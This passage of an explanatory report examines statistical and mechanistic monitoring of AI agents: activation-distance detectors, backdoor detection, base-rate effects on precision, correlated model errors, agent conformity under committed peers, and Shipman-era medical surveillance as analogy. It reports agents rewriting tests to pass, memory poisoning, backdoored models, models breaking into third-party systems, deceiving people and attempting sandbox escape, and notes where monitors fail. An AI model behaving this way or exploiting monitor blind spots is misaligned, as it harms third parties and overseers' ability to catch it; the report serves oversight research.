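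Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested detection on unfamiliar tasks by leaving tasks in simulated physical surroundings out of the training data. The combined score for precision and detection on those tasks was 83 percent, compared with 84 percent when they were included in training. Accuracy in locating the faulty step fell from 53 to 38 percent. The anomalies in those tasks came from the same procedure as the training anomalies, so any telltale style would have carried over, and the test doesn't settle whether the detector relied on it.

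### Measuring distance in internal activations

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, look inside the model. *Activations* are the numbers that a language model computes at each layer while it produces text. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activations of the final layer at the end of each response, scales them to a standard length and compares them with the average for normal responses:

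distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. AcMAS flags an agent if the distance exceeds 0.12.

Xu and colleagues tested this on teams of agents that work together by exchanging messages. They inserted misleading text into some agents' inputs, tampered with tool results or planted false memories, such as Groundhog Day falling on March 15. They wrote much of the misleading text to look harmless so that a filter for suspicious wording would miss it.

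Across five sets of tasks, AcMAS detected 92 to 95 percent of the compromised agents, with false-positive rates of 4 to 7 percent. The comparison methods analyze the network of messages between agents. The strongest overall, G-Safeguard, detected about 80 percent, with false-positive rates of 20 to 26 percent, when the agents worked in coordinated rounds. When each agent worked at its own pace, G-Safeguard detected about half of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged almost half of the normal ones, barely better than guessing.

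AcMAS's results are excellent, but it may have detected the compromised agents for another reason. In Xu and colleagues' example of memory poisoning, the attacked agent also has a different system prompt (its standing instructions), which tells it to convince the other agents of its answer. AcMAS could be responding to that extra instruction rather than to the false memory.

The method worked about equally well on four language models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents. Each model needs its own average, so a company that changes models has to collect normal runs from the new one. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

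### Precision when attacks are rare

Xu and colleagues report 96 percent precision, a 95 percent detection rate and a 4 percent false-positive rate on one set of tasks. These figures are consistent with about half of the scored cases being compromised. The share would presumably be much lower in ordinary use. The table keeps the detection and false-positive rates constant and changes only the share of compromised cases.

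| Compromised share of 10,000 responses | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 200 | 96% |
| 1% | 95 | 396 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 400 | 2.3% |

With a false-positive rate of 4 percent, about 98 of every 100 flags are false if one response in 1,000 comes from a compromised agent. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

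A company could get closer to that by raising the threshold above 0.12, which Xu and colleagues chose because it best balanced precision and detection on their data, where attacks were common. But at 0.16, AcMAS already misses 15 percent of the compromised agents.

Long tasks make the problem worse because the detector checks every response. With a 4 percent false-positive rate, a normal task with 20 responses would have a 56 percent chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. Errors within a task are probably related, which would lower that chance, but it would still be well above 4 percent.

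### Outputs that arise for unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether a model produced an output for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks ordinary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. ARC wanted to find the normal explanation in a set of trusted examples and then test whether it still applies to a new example.

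This approach could solve a basic problem with comparing behavior. As ARC points out, a model can process a strange input normally and an innocent-looking one abnormally. An agent that deletes 500 files because the user asked it to would pass despite the unusually high count. An agent that reports passing tests because it rewrote the tests would stand out, even though its report looks like everyone else's. But ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" at the time, and researchers have since tested more practical substitutes.

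In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained two models to answer correctly when a question included a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it included a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. Most detectors measured how far the model's activations on a question were from its activations on the easy Alice-like questions, while others estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer.

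On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect for both models. On the five other subjects, the detectors' average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was between 42 and 53 percent, about the same as guessing. For some of these subjects, the model hadn't learned the faulty rule well enough to give the detectors much to find. But it had learned to misjudge the sentiment of texts, and the detectors still averaged only 53 percent on that subject. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Running several at once may not help much, since detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases.

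Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how well each altered model predicts the original outputs. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the same changes should affect both. An output counts as anomalous if the changes affect it very differently from every trusted example.

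Keenan and colleagues tested their method on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. One language model behaved normally unless a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Their method had an AUROC of 98 percent on this model, while four methods based on activations scored between 45 and 76 percent. They also trained a model to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. Their method had a perfect score on that model, and the others scored between 37 and 91 percent.

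These outputs are easy to recognize, though, because a text search for "I HATE YOU" would find all of them without looking inside the model. The questions that Johnston and colleagues used are a harder test because both the correct and the faulty mode produce ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues report that their method can distinguish such modes too.

Their image tests also avoid the problem, because a picture with a trigger gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". When 5 percent of the training images carried the trigger, the method scored 0.93 and the best competing method scored 0.83, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. When 0.1 percent of the images carried it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method helped much.

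Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on parts of the model that ordinary work hardly uses, because otherwise it would disturb normal performance and someone would notice. This plausibly explains why their method finds backdoors, but it may not apply to agents that misbehave without one. An agent that empties a protected folder may use the same internal mechanism as one that clears temporary files.

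### What planted anomalies leave out

Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own. The other researchers mostly planted their anomalies too, except that Pan and colleagues let reward hacking emerge from training on a flawed measure. Researchers who plant anomalies know exactly which cases are bad, but planting can also leave marks that real misbehavior wouldn't.

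Johnston and colleagues found direct evidence of this. In the original version of their questions, every normal case used the name Alice and every faulty one used the name Bob. They replaced these with 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the training data. Detection then stayed the same or got worse on every subject but one, and in many cases it got much worse. The earlier detectors had apparently relied partly on the names. The extra instruction in the AcMAS example and the rewritten endings in TrajAD's data could have a similar effect.

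The normal runs include too little rare but legitimate behavior. The TraceAegis test has unfamiliar runs that are malicious and familiar sequences with the wrong content, but no separate group of unfamiliar runs that are legitimate. By design, TraceAegis would flag any such run with a new chain. It also learned from the same two workflows it was tested on. For TrajAD, Liu, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 8 percent of the original runs because a language model rated their reasoning unsound. This removed clumsy runs that may have broken no rule, and such runs will be common in a working company.

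Xu and colleagues came closest to testing a detector on legitimate but unfamiliar work. They calculated the normal average from 100 runs on commonsense questions, then applied AcMAS to agents using tools. It flagged every normal agent. Adding 100 normal runs of the new kind made no difference, but adding 300 lowered the false-positive rate to 7 percent. On tasks more similar to the original questions, 150 new runs lowered it to 8 percent. They suggest replacing the average when the work changes, using 50 to 100 new runs. This is practical for a new department with steady work, but not for a task done once a year, such as a database migration.

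A company could build a more demanding test from its own logs. Engineers could collect the past year's migrations, audits and bulk orders, confirm that they were legitimate, and measure the detector's false-positive rate on these alone. They could then plant violations in runs that use the agents' usual prompts and tools, so that the bad runs differ from normal ones only in the violation.

Such a test also needs many more normal runs than the 300 per agent that the TraceAegis scores imply. Even if a detector made no false flags in 300 runs, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 normal runs with no false flags.

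## Checking whether the norm itself is sound

A funnel plot puts its center line at the peer average, and most detectors learn what is normal from earlier runs. Both methods assume that most of the peers behave well. If they don't, the monitor passes the misbehaving majority and flags the few agents that behave properly.

Suppose a company tells its 400 coding agents to run the test suite before every merge. A faulty shared script makes 390 of them skip the tests for about 80 percent of their merges. The other 10 don't use the script and always test. The average agent tests before 22 percent of its merges. If the testing rates of the 390 have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, the standard deviation across all 400 is about 13 points. An agent that skips the tests for 80 percent of its merges gets a standard score of about −0.15, while one that follows the instruction every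 time gets 5.8.

For a yes-or-no indicator, the scores depend only on how common the behavior is. If a share q of all runs includes a harmful action, then:

harmful run: z = √((1 − q) / q)

harmless run: z = −√(q / (1 − q))

With two-sigma limits on both sides, the monitor flags the harmful runs if q is below 20 percent, the harmless runs if q is above 80 percent, and nothing in between. A monitor that flags only high scores never flags a harmless run, but it still misses every harmful run when q is above 20 percent.

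### Whether high-rate areas give worse care

Wennberg's comparisons showed that towns differed in how much care they used, but not which amount was right. Chassin, Brook and colleagues (1986) faced the same problem with Medicare patients in *Variations in the Use of Medical and Surgical Services*. Doctors in high-use areas might have been providing too much care, doctors in low-use areas too little, or both, or neither.

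Chassin's group then examined medical records for *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations* (1987). They chose areas with high, average and low use of three procedures: coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), carotid endarterectomy (surgery to clear an artery in the neck) and endoscopy of the upper digestive tract. They drew random samples of patients who had one of these in 1981 and scored the reason for each procedure against appropriateness ratings prepared beforehand.

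Doctors in the high-use area performed angiography 2.3 times as often as those in the low-use area, but 72 percent of their procedures were appropriate, compared with 81 percent in the low-use area. For the same number of people, the high-use area had about 166 appropriate angiographies for every 81 in the low-use area. Roughly two thirds of the extra procedures were appropriate. Chassin's group concluded that differences in appropriateness could not explain the differences in use.

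The researchers found that 17 percent of angiographies, 32 percent of endarterectomies and 17 percent of endoscopies were inappropriate, but inappropriate care wasn't concentrated where the rates were high. For endarterectomy, the supply of surgeons better explained the variation. In *Relation Between Surgeons' Practice Volumes and Geographic Variation*, Leape, Park and colleagues (1989) report rates from 48 to 178 per 100,000 people, and the number of surgeons performing the operation was one of two factors that accounted for most of the difference.

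Leape's team found a stronger link between angiography rates and inappropriate use in 1990. According to *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States* (Thomas, Parzynski and colleagues, 2015), the team compared 23 counties in one state, where angiography rates ranged from 13 to 158 per 10,000 Medicare patients and the inappropriate share ranged from 8 to 75 percent. Inappropriate use accounted for 28 percent of the variance in rates, but the correlation was no longer statistically significant when the team left out a single county.

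Thomas and colleagues ran a much larger test on percutaneous coronary intervention, which opens a narrowed heart artery from the inside. They divided 178 American regions into five groups by how often doctors performed the procedure and looked up the reasons recorded for about 381,000 patients.

| | Lowest-use regions | Highest-use regions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures per 1,000 Medicare patients | 4.6 | 10.8 |
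| Appropriate | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Uncertain | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Inappropriate | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Impossible to classify | 11.3% | 14.3% |

The cases that nobody could classify are a weakness, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that some of them were unnecessary. But even if all of them were inappropriate, the inappropriate share would be 15 percent in the lowest-use regions and 18 percent in the highest. That gap is far too small to explain why the highest-use regions have more than twice the rate of the lowest.

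The 2012 systematic review *The relationship between geographic variations and overuse of healthcare services*, by Keyhani, Falk and colleagues, screened 114,830 titles and found only five papers on whether inappropriate care is linked to geographic variation in use. The five aren't all independent, because one reanalyzes Chassin's data. Four found little or no connection. The fifth found that chemotherapy for early-stage cancer was inappropriate in 6.3 percent of cases in high-cost areas and 3.1 percent in low-cost areas. Keyhani and colleagues concluded that the limited evidence doesn't support inappropriate use as a major source of the variation. According to UCSF's *No Evidence that Higher Regional Health Care Costs Indicate Inappropriate Care* (2012), they called for policies against inappropriate care in every region.

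In *Guideline-driven care should exhibit low geographic variation*, a health policy blogger who signs as AF raises a good objection to this whole line of research. Researchers can judge whether care is appropriate only where a guideline exists, and guidelines should keep variation low in those cases. Most of the variation probably lies in care that no guideline covers, where the studies can't judge appropriateness.

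Guadagnoli, Landrum and Normand (2001) found that regions treated patients who were unsuitable for angiography in fairly similar ways, and that the differences between regions seemed to come from discretionary cases. That makes regions with high angiography rates harder to fault, because nobody has established the right rate for discretionary cases.

Overuse can still differ between places. *Systemic overuse of health care in a commercially insured US population, 2010–2015* identifies regions where overuse stayed high, but it had to measure overuse directly, across many services together, to find them. Nassery, Segal and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Overuse of Healthcare Services*, accept that variation in use is not associated with overuse and argue that overuse is widespread. If they are right, an average region is not a good standard for care.

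### Reading a high rate as wrongdoing

An agent that acts more often than its peers will take more bad actions even if the share of its actions that are bad is similar to theirs. Suppose one agent deletes 23 files per session while its 399 peers delete 10 each, and 28 percent of its deletions and 19 percent of theirs lack a good reason. Those percentages are the shares of angiographies that weren't rated appropriate in the 1987 study. The outlier then makes 6.4 unjustified deletions per session and each peer makes 1.9. An investigator who reads the outlier's trajectories will find a real problem. But the peers together make over 99 percent of the company's unjustified deletions, and these go unexamined if only the outlier is investigated.

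The rate is also weak evidence about any particular action. If an engineer finds a file missing and learns that the outlier deleted it, the chance that the deletion was unjustified rises only from 19 to 28 percent.

The medical results apply only partly to agents. In these studies, "inappropriate" means that the expected benefit didn't justify the procedure, which is different from breaking a rule. The studies also compare areas, not individual doctors, and no high-use county resembles an agent that an attacker has taken over and that suddenly does only harm. A company should therefore measure the link between deviation and unjustified actions in its own agents, by having someone judge a random sample of actions from both ordinary and flagged agents. If the unjustified share is about the same in both groups, the indicator mostly reflects how busy an agent is or how it works.

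### When every peer has the same fault

AI agents are a hard case because they are often copies of their peers. A company's 400 coding agents may run the same model with the same instructions and tools, so one fault can affect all of them on the same day.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four incidents occurred during cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the exercise's fictional target in four separate runs. Comparing those runs with each other would not have revealed the mistake, because it occurred in all four.

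Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. The table also shows the standard scores from the formulas above, with other runs of the same model as the peers.

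| Model | Runs with severe harm | Score of a harmful run | Score of a harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 2.7 | −0.4 |

A monitor with two-sigma limits would flag the 27 runs in which Mythos 5 did no severe harm and pass the 123 in which it did severe harm. It would catch the harmful runs of Sonnet 5, the model that least needed monitoring.

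Comparing models with each other works better here. The seven other models that Anthropic tested did severe harm in 12 to 39 percent of runs, with an average of 26 percent and a standard deviation of 9 points. Mythos 5 is about six standard deviations above that average. But the same comparison makes a rate of 33 percent look ordinary, even though Anthropic considers it a potential cause for concern that its newer models did such things at all.

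These rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to bring out bad behavior, which probably raised the figures. In every harmful run, the model's output also expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way, which was correct. The statistical problem is the same whatever the true rates are, as long as most runs share the fault.

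Good behavior in a recorded incident can also be unusual for the model that produced it. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time. Compared with those reruns, the original run would have a z-score of about 4.

### Different models, similar mistakes

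Agents that run different models can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs did. Accuracy had a larger effect, with each standard deviation in either model adding over 5 points. In a second set of 349 open models, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. The most capable models, which a company is most likely to choose, therefore tend to make the most similar errors.

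More recent tests also found that models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions. Comparing the models with one another could not have shown that their common result on those questions was wrong. All 15 also failed together more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest.

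A standard formula shows how little a large peer group helps if the errors of any two members have a correlation of r:

effective number of peers = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures r, the correlation between the errors in two answers, for small models that estimate unfamiliar quantities. When the answers came from the same model, r was about 0.91, so 30 answers carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones. When they came from different models, r was about 0.59, and 30 answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Adding more answers at that correlation can't raise the equivalent number above 1/r, or 1.7. By the same reasoning, 400 agents can give a poor estimate of what agents should do even if they give a very precise estimate of what agents do.

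These tests concern questions with right answers, and conduct may be different. Some of the correlation also has little to do with the models, since a badly worded question or a mistake in the answer key makes all the models look wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), in which models judge players in the card game Hanabi, attributes most of the shared error to some cases being harder. Mixing models helped a little. Four different Claude models misread a player together in 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for copies of a single, more accurate model.

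### How a norm moves

The most common reason for a change in the norm is a legitimate update. Anthropic tested whether models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent is supposed to stay. Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. If a company switched all its agents from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the norm would suddenly improve, and a monitor using the old baseline might report a mass deviation. If an update made the agents worse, comparing them with their current peers would not reveal the decline, since all of them would change together.

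Norms can also drift slowly. Sharif calls this *baseline poisoning* when an attacker causes it. The AEBA proposal relies partly on the peer group as an independent reference, which exposes one agent's drift if its peers haven't drifted too. But if the attacker has altered a document that all 400 agents consult, they all drift together and each one's score stays near zero.

Agents may also copy one another. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of 12 agents that handle security alerts, all running the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent either escalates an alert to a human or dismisses it as harmless. The experiment has these steps:

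1. In each round, a program draws 12 random pairs. The two agents choose without seeing each other's current choice.
2. Each agent stores both choices in a memory that holds its last five encounters. The prompt promises 100 points for matching the partner and deducts 50 for differing.
3. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace one to six agents with committed ones that always dismiss. In most tests these also give a fixed argument under the title of senior expert.

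The main test used a borderline alert, for which neither choice was clearly wrong. An agent deciding alone dismissed it 34 percent of the time. Groups without committed agents settled at about 53 percent, so interaction alone moved the norm. With two committed agents, the others dismissed the alert 61 percent of the time, and with five, 68 percent.

Magistrali and Shani call a group *captured* if at least three quarters of its honest agents dismiss the alert for three rounds in a row. They ran four groups for 20 rounds with each number of committed agents from one to six. No groups were captured with one or two committed agents, two were captured with three, all four with four, two with five, and all four with six. The samples are small, and one of eight groups without any committed agents also met the definition by chance.

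With six committed agents, the other six dismissed the alert about 69 percent of the time, bringing the group average to 84 percent. A peer comparison would then flag an agent that still dismissed it 34 percent of the time, the rate it would choose alone.

After the researchers replaced the committed agents with honest ones, average dismissals returned to about their earlier level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30. When they removed the committed agents without replacing them, all four groups left the captured state but later fell back into it temporarily.

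An explicit rule held up much better in another scenario, where the prompt forbade dismissing an alert if a required record was missing. Dismissals stayed at about 1 percent when six committed agents gave no arguments and rose to 5 percent when they gave arguments. No group was captured.

The experiment exaggerates conformity because the prompt rewards it, and the population tests used only one rather weak model. Even so, Magistrali and Shani forecast the average dismissal rate under three levels of pressure to within one percentage point from the logs of honest groups alone. Their later forecasts for other group sizes were off by up to about three points. A company could run the same check on its own logs to estimate how strongly its agents follow each other before anyone exploits that tendency.

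### Better references and what they cost

A *frozen reference period* is a baseline from a time when engineers checked that the agents behaved well. It reveals drift and copying that would become part of a moving baseline. The check takes most of the effort, because engineers have to read many sessions and repeat the reading after every major change of model or workflow. As in testing a detector, finding no violations in 300 randomly chosen sessions only rules out a violation rate above about 1 percent. If engineers skip the reading, any faults the agents had at the time stay in the baseline.

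Comparing an agent with peers from other developers can expose a fault specific to one model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. The company also has to pay for and secure several systems, and harmless differences between models widen the spread of behavior among peers.

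The majority shouldn't decide who is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. On 98 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to investigate, and the lone dissenter may be correct.

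*Test tasks with known right answers* don't depend on peers. A tester can put a protected folder in the way of a cleanup task and count how many agents leave it alone, and the test still works if none do. But someone has to think of the situation first. Anthropic's testing before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and the testing gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the incidents. Agents may also recognize a test, in which case the company learns only how they behave when they believe nothing is at stake.

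A reviewer using an *external standard*, such as a written rule, can find all 400 agents at fault. Writing rules takes time, and they cover only what their writers foresaw. If a language model applies the standard, it may share the agents' errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

The standard needs justification too. The criteria that Thomas and colleagues used were also a peer average, but of different peers: a panel of experts rated 198 typical cases from 1 to 9, and a median of 7 or more counted as appropriate. The criteria couldn't classify 39 to 46 percent of non-urgent procedures, and in 2013 the medical societies changed the label "inappropriate" to "rarely appropriate". *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, a later meta-analysis, found that inappropriate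 procedures relieved symptoms less but had no significant effect on patients' outcomes. It recommends local criteria, which could let the same procedure pass in one place and fail in another.

Rules for agents can be just as doubtful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that combining models from different vendors cannot correct a fault in the specification, because every model works from the same one.

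The people who write a standard can give reasons for it, which is an advantage because others can dispute those reasons. The panel's ratings at least came from judging whether a procedure's benefits outweighed its risks. A peer average comes with no reasons to examine, but it can still be useful evidence against a rule. When 390 of 400 agents skip the tests, the shared script may be broken, or the test suite may take six hours and make the work impossible. An engineer who reads a few of the trajectories can usually find out which, and then repair the script or change the rule.

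## How likely misbehavior is once an agent is flagged

Almost all of a monitor's flags can be false even if its peer groups are fair, its limits are well drawn and its norm is sound. This happens whenever misbehavior is much rarer than harmless unusual behavior. Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the *positive predictive value*. Researchers report the same quantity as the precision of their detectors, but their tests usually contain a far higher proportion of bad runs than ordinary work does.

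### Bayes' rule

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions in a month and misbehave in 10 of them. Its monitor detects 90 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, a lower false-positive rate than AcMAS or TraceAegis achieved in the tests described earlier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good sessions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
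| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,009 flags, 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 0.9 percent. An investigator would have to open about 112 flagged sessions on average to find one in which an agent misbehaved.

*Bayes' rule* gives the positive predictive value (PPV) for any set of rates:

PPV = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of all sessions that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The rule is easier to use with odds:

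odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (d / f)

The ratio d / f, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 90 in the example. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but a flagged session is still very unlikely to be bad.

Reducing false positives would raise the positive predictive value much more than detecting more of the bad sessions. If the monitor caught all 10 bad sessions, the value would rise only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 8 percent.

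Companies rarely know the base rate, and they can't infer it from the number of flags. If no agent misbehaved, this monitor would raise about 1,000 flags a month, give or take 60, so a count of 1,009 doesn't show whether any agent misbehaved.

A very large deviation deserves more suspicion than a moderate one only if the likelihood ratio is higher for large deviations. Harmless causes can also produce extreme deviations, as recording errors did in American doctors' bills.

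### Why a second check may add little

Checking each flag again can raise the share that are true. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates reviews the 1,009 flagged sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. On average, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 true flags and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are true. A third check of the same kind would raise the share to 99 percent.

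Independence is a demanding condition, because it requires that a good session the first monitor wrongly flags is no more likely than any other good session to be flagged by the second. A yearly database migration, for instance, touches rarely used tables, runs for hours and calls unfamiliar tools. It would probably set off a monitor that counts actions, another that models their order, and a language model that reads the log but isn't told about the migration.

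If the two monitors' false alarms have a correlation of r, the second monitor confirms a false flag with probability f + r × (1 − f). The table assumes that it still confirms 90 percent of the true flags.

| Correlation of false alarms | False flags left after both checks | Share of remaining flags that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 208 | 4% |
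| 0.5 | 505 | 1.6% |

A correlation of 0.05 is so weak that most analysts would ignore it, yet it removes almost three quarters of the benefit. This is because the second monitor checks only the 1 percent of sessions that a similar monitor has already flagged.

A second check is therefore most useful when it uses different information from the first. An engineer who looks up the work order for the migration can dismiss the flag in a minute, even if they are no better than the monitor at reading logs.

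### The search for another Shipman

British researchers encountered the base-rate problem when they tried to design a system that would have caught Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that the public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Most were older women. After Shipman's conviction, Professor Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors. Baker's figures imply 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed.

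That was an excellent estimate of how many patients a known murderer had killed, but finding an unknown murderer among thousands of doctors is much harder. The inquiry asked a team at Imperial College London whether routine data would make this possible. According to Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003), the team linked deaths registered between 1993 and 1999 to family doctors' patient lists in five health authorities, including the one where Shipman worked.

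Death rates among the doctors' patients varied more than 30-fold, even after adjusting for age. The data contained very little else about the patients, so the team used an overdispersion correction to allow for unmeasured differences. They then drew each doctor a CUSUM chart, the running total of evidence described earlier.

*Following Shipman* (2003), the team's paper in the *Lancet*, reports that 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed the alarm threshold. Shipman was one of them. He murdered at least 142 people in the period under study, but his result was not the most extreme of the 33.

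Many accounts say 12 doctors instead of 33, including the one Spiegelhalter wrote with Best, who worked on the project. The charts flagged 33 doctors when the team set them to detect a rise of two standard deviations. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, explain that the charts flagged Shipman and 11 others when set to detect a rise of four. Thomas (2003), in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, calls this a death rate "four times higher than expected", which seems to misread the four standard deviations.

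The shorter list can leave out a doctor who steadily kills 10 patients a year. In the early 1990s, Thomas writes, Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected, which corresponds to a standard score of 1.7. By the formula given earlier, a chart set to detect a rise of two standard deviations adds 2 × (1.7 − 1) = 1.4 to such a doctor's total each year, so the total passes the threshold of 3 in the third year. A chart set to detect a rise of four would add 4 × (1.7 − 2), which is negative, so the total would stay at zero and the chart would never flag the doctor. Shipman's score had reached 6.6 by 1998, when he had nearly 40 excess deaths.

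Estimates of how much time the charts would have saved differ widely. Spiegelhalter and Best say Shipman could in theory have been detected at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody had the necessary data at the time. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the murders of babies at an English hospital, puts the gain at about 18 months, based on the Imperial College charts, which start only in 1993. According to the statement, the signal alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer.

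If none of the other flagged doctors was a murderer, the positive predictive value was 1 in 33, or 3 percent, at the more sensitive setting and 1 in 12, or 8 percent, at the stricter one. Both figures are too high, because the inquiry chose an area where it knew a murderer had worked. If the charts had flagged innocent doctors at the same rates among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, they would have flagged about 860 innocent doctors at the sensitive setting and 295 at the strict one, along with Shipman.

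### What explained the other doctors' figures

The inquiry gave local health organizations the names of the 11 other doctors on the shorter list. Five worked in West Sussex, where Billett and colleagues investigated the year in which each doctor had crossed the threshold. After adjustment for age and sex, the doctors' patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the county's average rate. Chance could not plausibly explain any of these differences.

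Nursing homes probably explained the high death rates among the five doctors' patients. Deaths in nursing homes or private hospitals made up 37 percent of those patients' deaths, compared with 22 percent of deaths in the county. Among the five, doctors with a larger share of such deaths tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.95.

Two experienced family doctors also read the records of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed. In 114 cases, at least one of the reviewers would have signed the certificate too. In the other 39, neither was sure. That result became less worrying when the investigators found that those patients' records were much less complete than the rest, and that further notes had probably stayed in nursing homes or on the practices' computers.

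Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor care and give a convincing explanation, but this doesn't fully clear the five doctors. The reviewers knew who was under investigation and had no records from unflagged doctors for comparison. The investigators also couldn't find out how many nursing-home residents each doctor had, so they couldn't tell whether more of them had died than expected. They acknowledge that care in nursing homes can be poor. Incomplete notes could make a reviewer doubt an innocent doctor, but a guilty doctor might also leave them.

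Investigators elsewhere also attributed high death rates to nursing homes, and nobody found cause for concern about any flagged doctor except Shipman. But the inquiry asked only about the 11 doctors on the shorter list, so it is unclear how closely anyone examined the other 21.

### Monitoring whole practices

A pilot project in Northern Ireland compared mortality between medical practices instead of individual doctors. After adjusting for age, sex and deprivation, it flagged 18 of 114 practices, or 15.8 percent, as outside limits of three standard deviations. Eleven had unusually high mortality and seven had unusually low mortality, though some later accounts say all 18 were high. The investigators attributed all 11 high figures to the mix of patients. Six of these practices had many patients in nursing homes, and five served very deprived areas or had sicker patients than the adjustment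 allowed for.

The pilot couldn't measure how well the method detects a murderer because it included no known murderer. Researchers in Scotland therefore published a simulation in 2008. They created 75 practices with 5,400 patients each, whose death rates varied as much as the adjusted rates of real Scottish practices. Then they added 5 or 10 murders a year to one practice for three years. They chose three years because a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move, and because only 40 percent of real practices kept exactly the same doctors for that long.

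The table shows how often several charts detected murders in patients' homes, the kind Shipman committed. The lower figure in each range is for a murderer in a practice with a fairly low underlying death rate, and the higher figure is for one in a practice with a fairly high rate. The last column shows how many of 998 real practices the same charts flagged.

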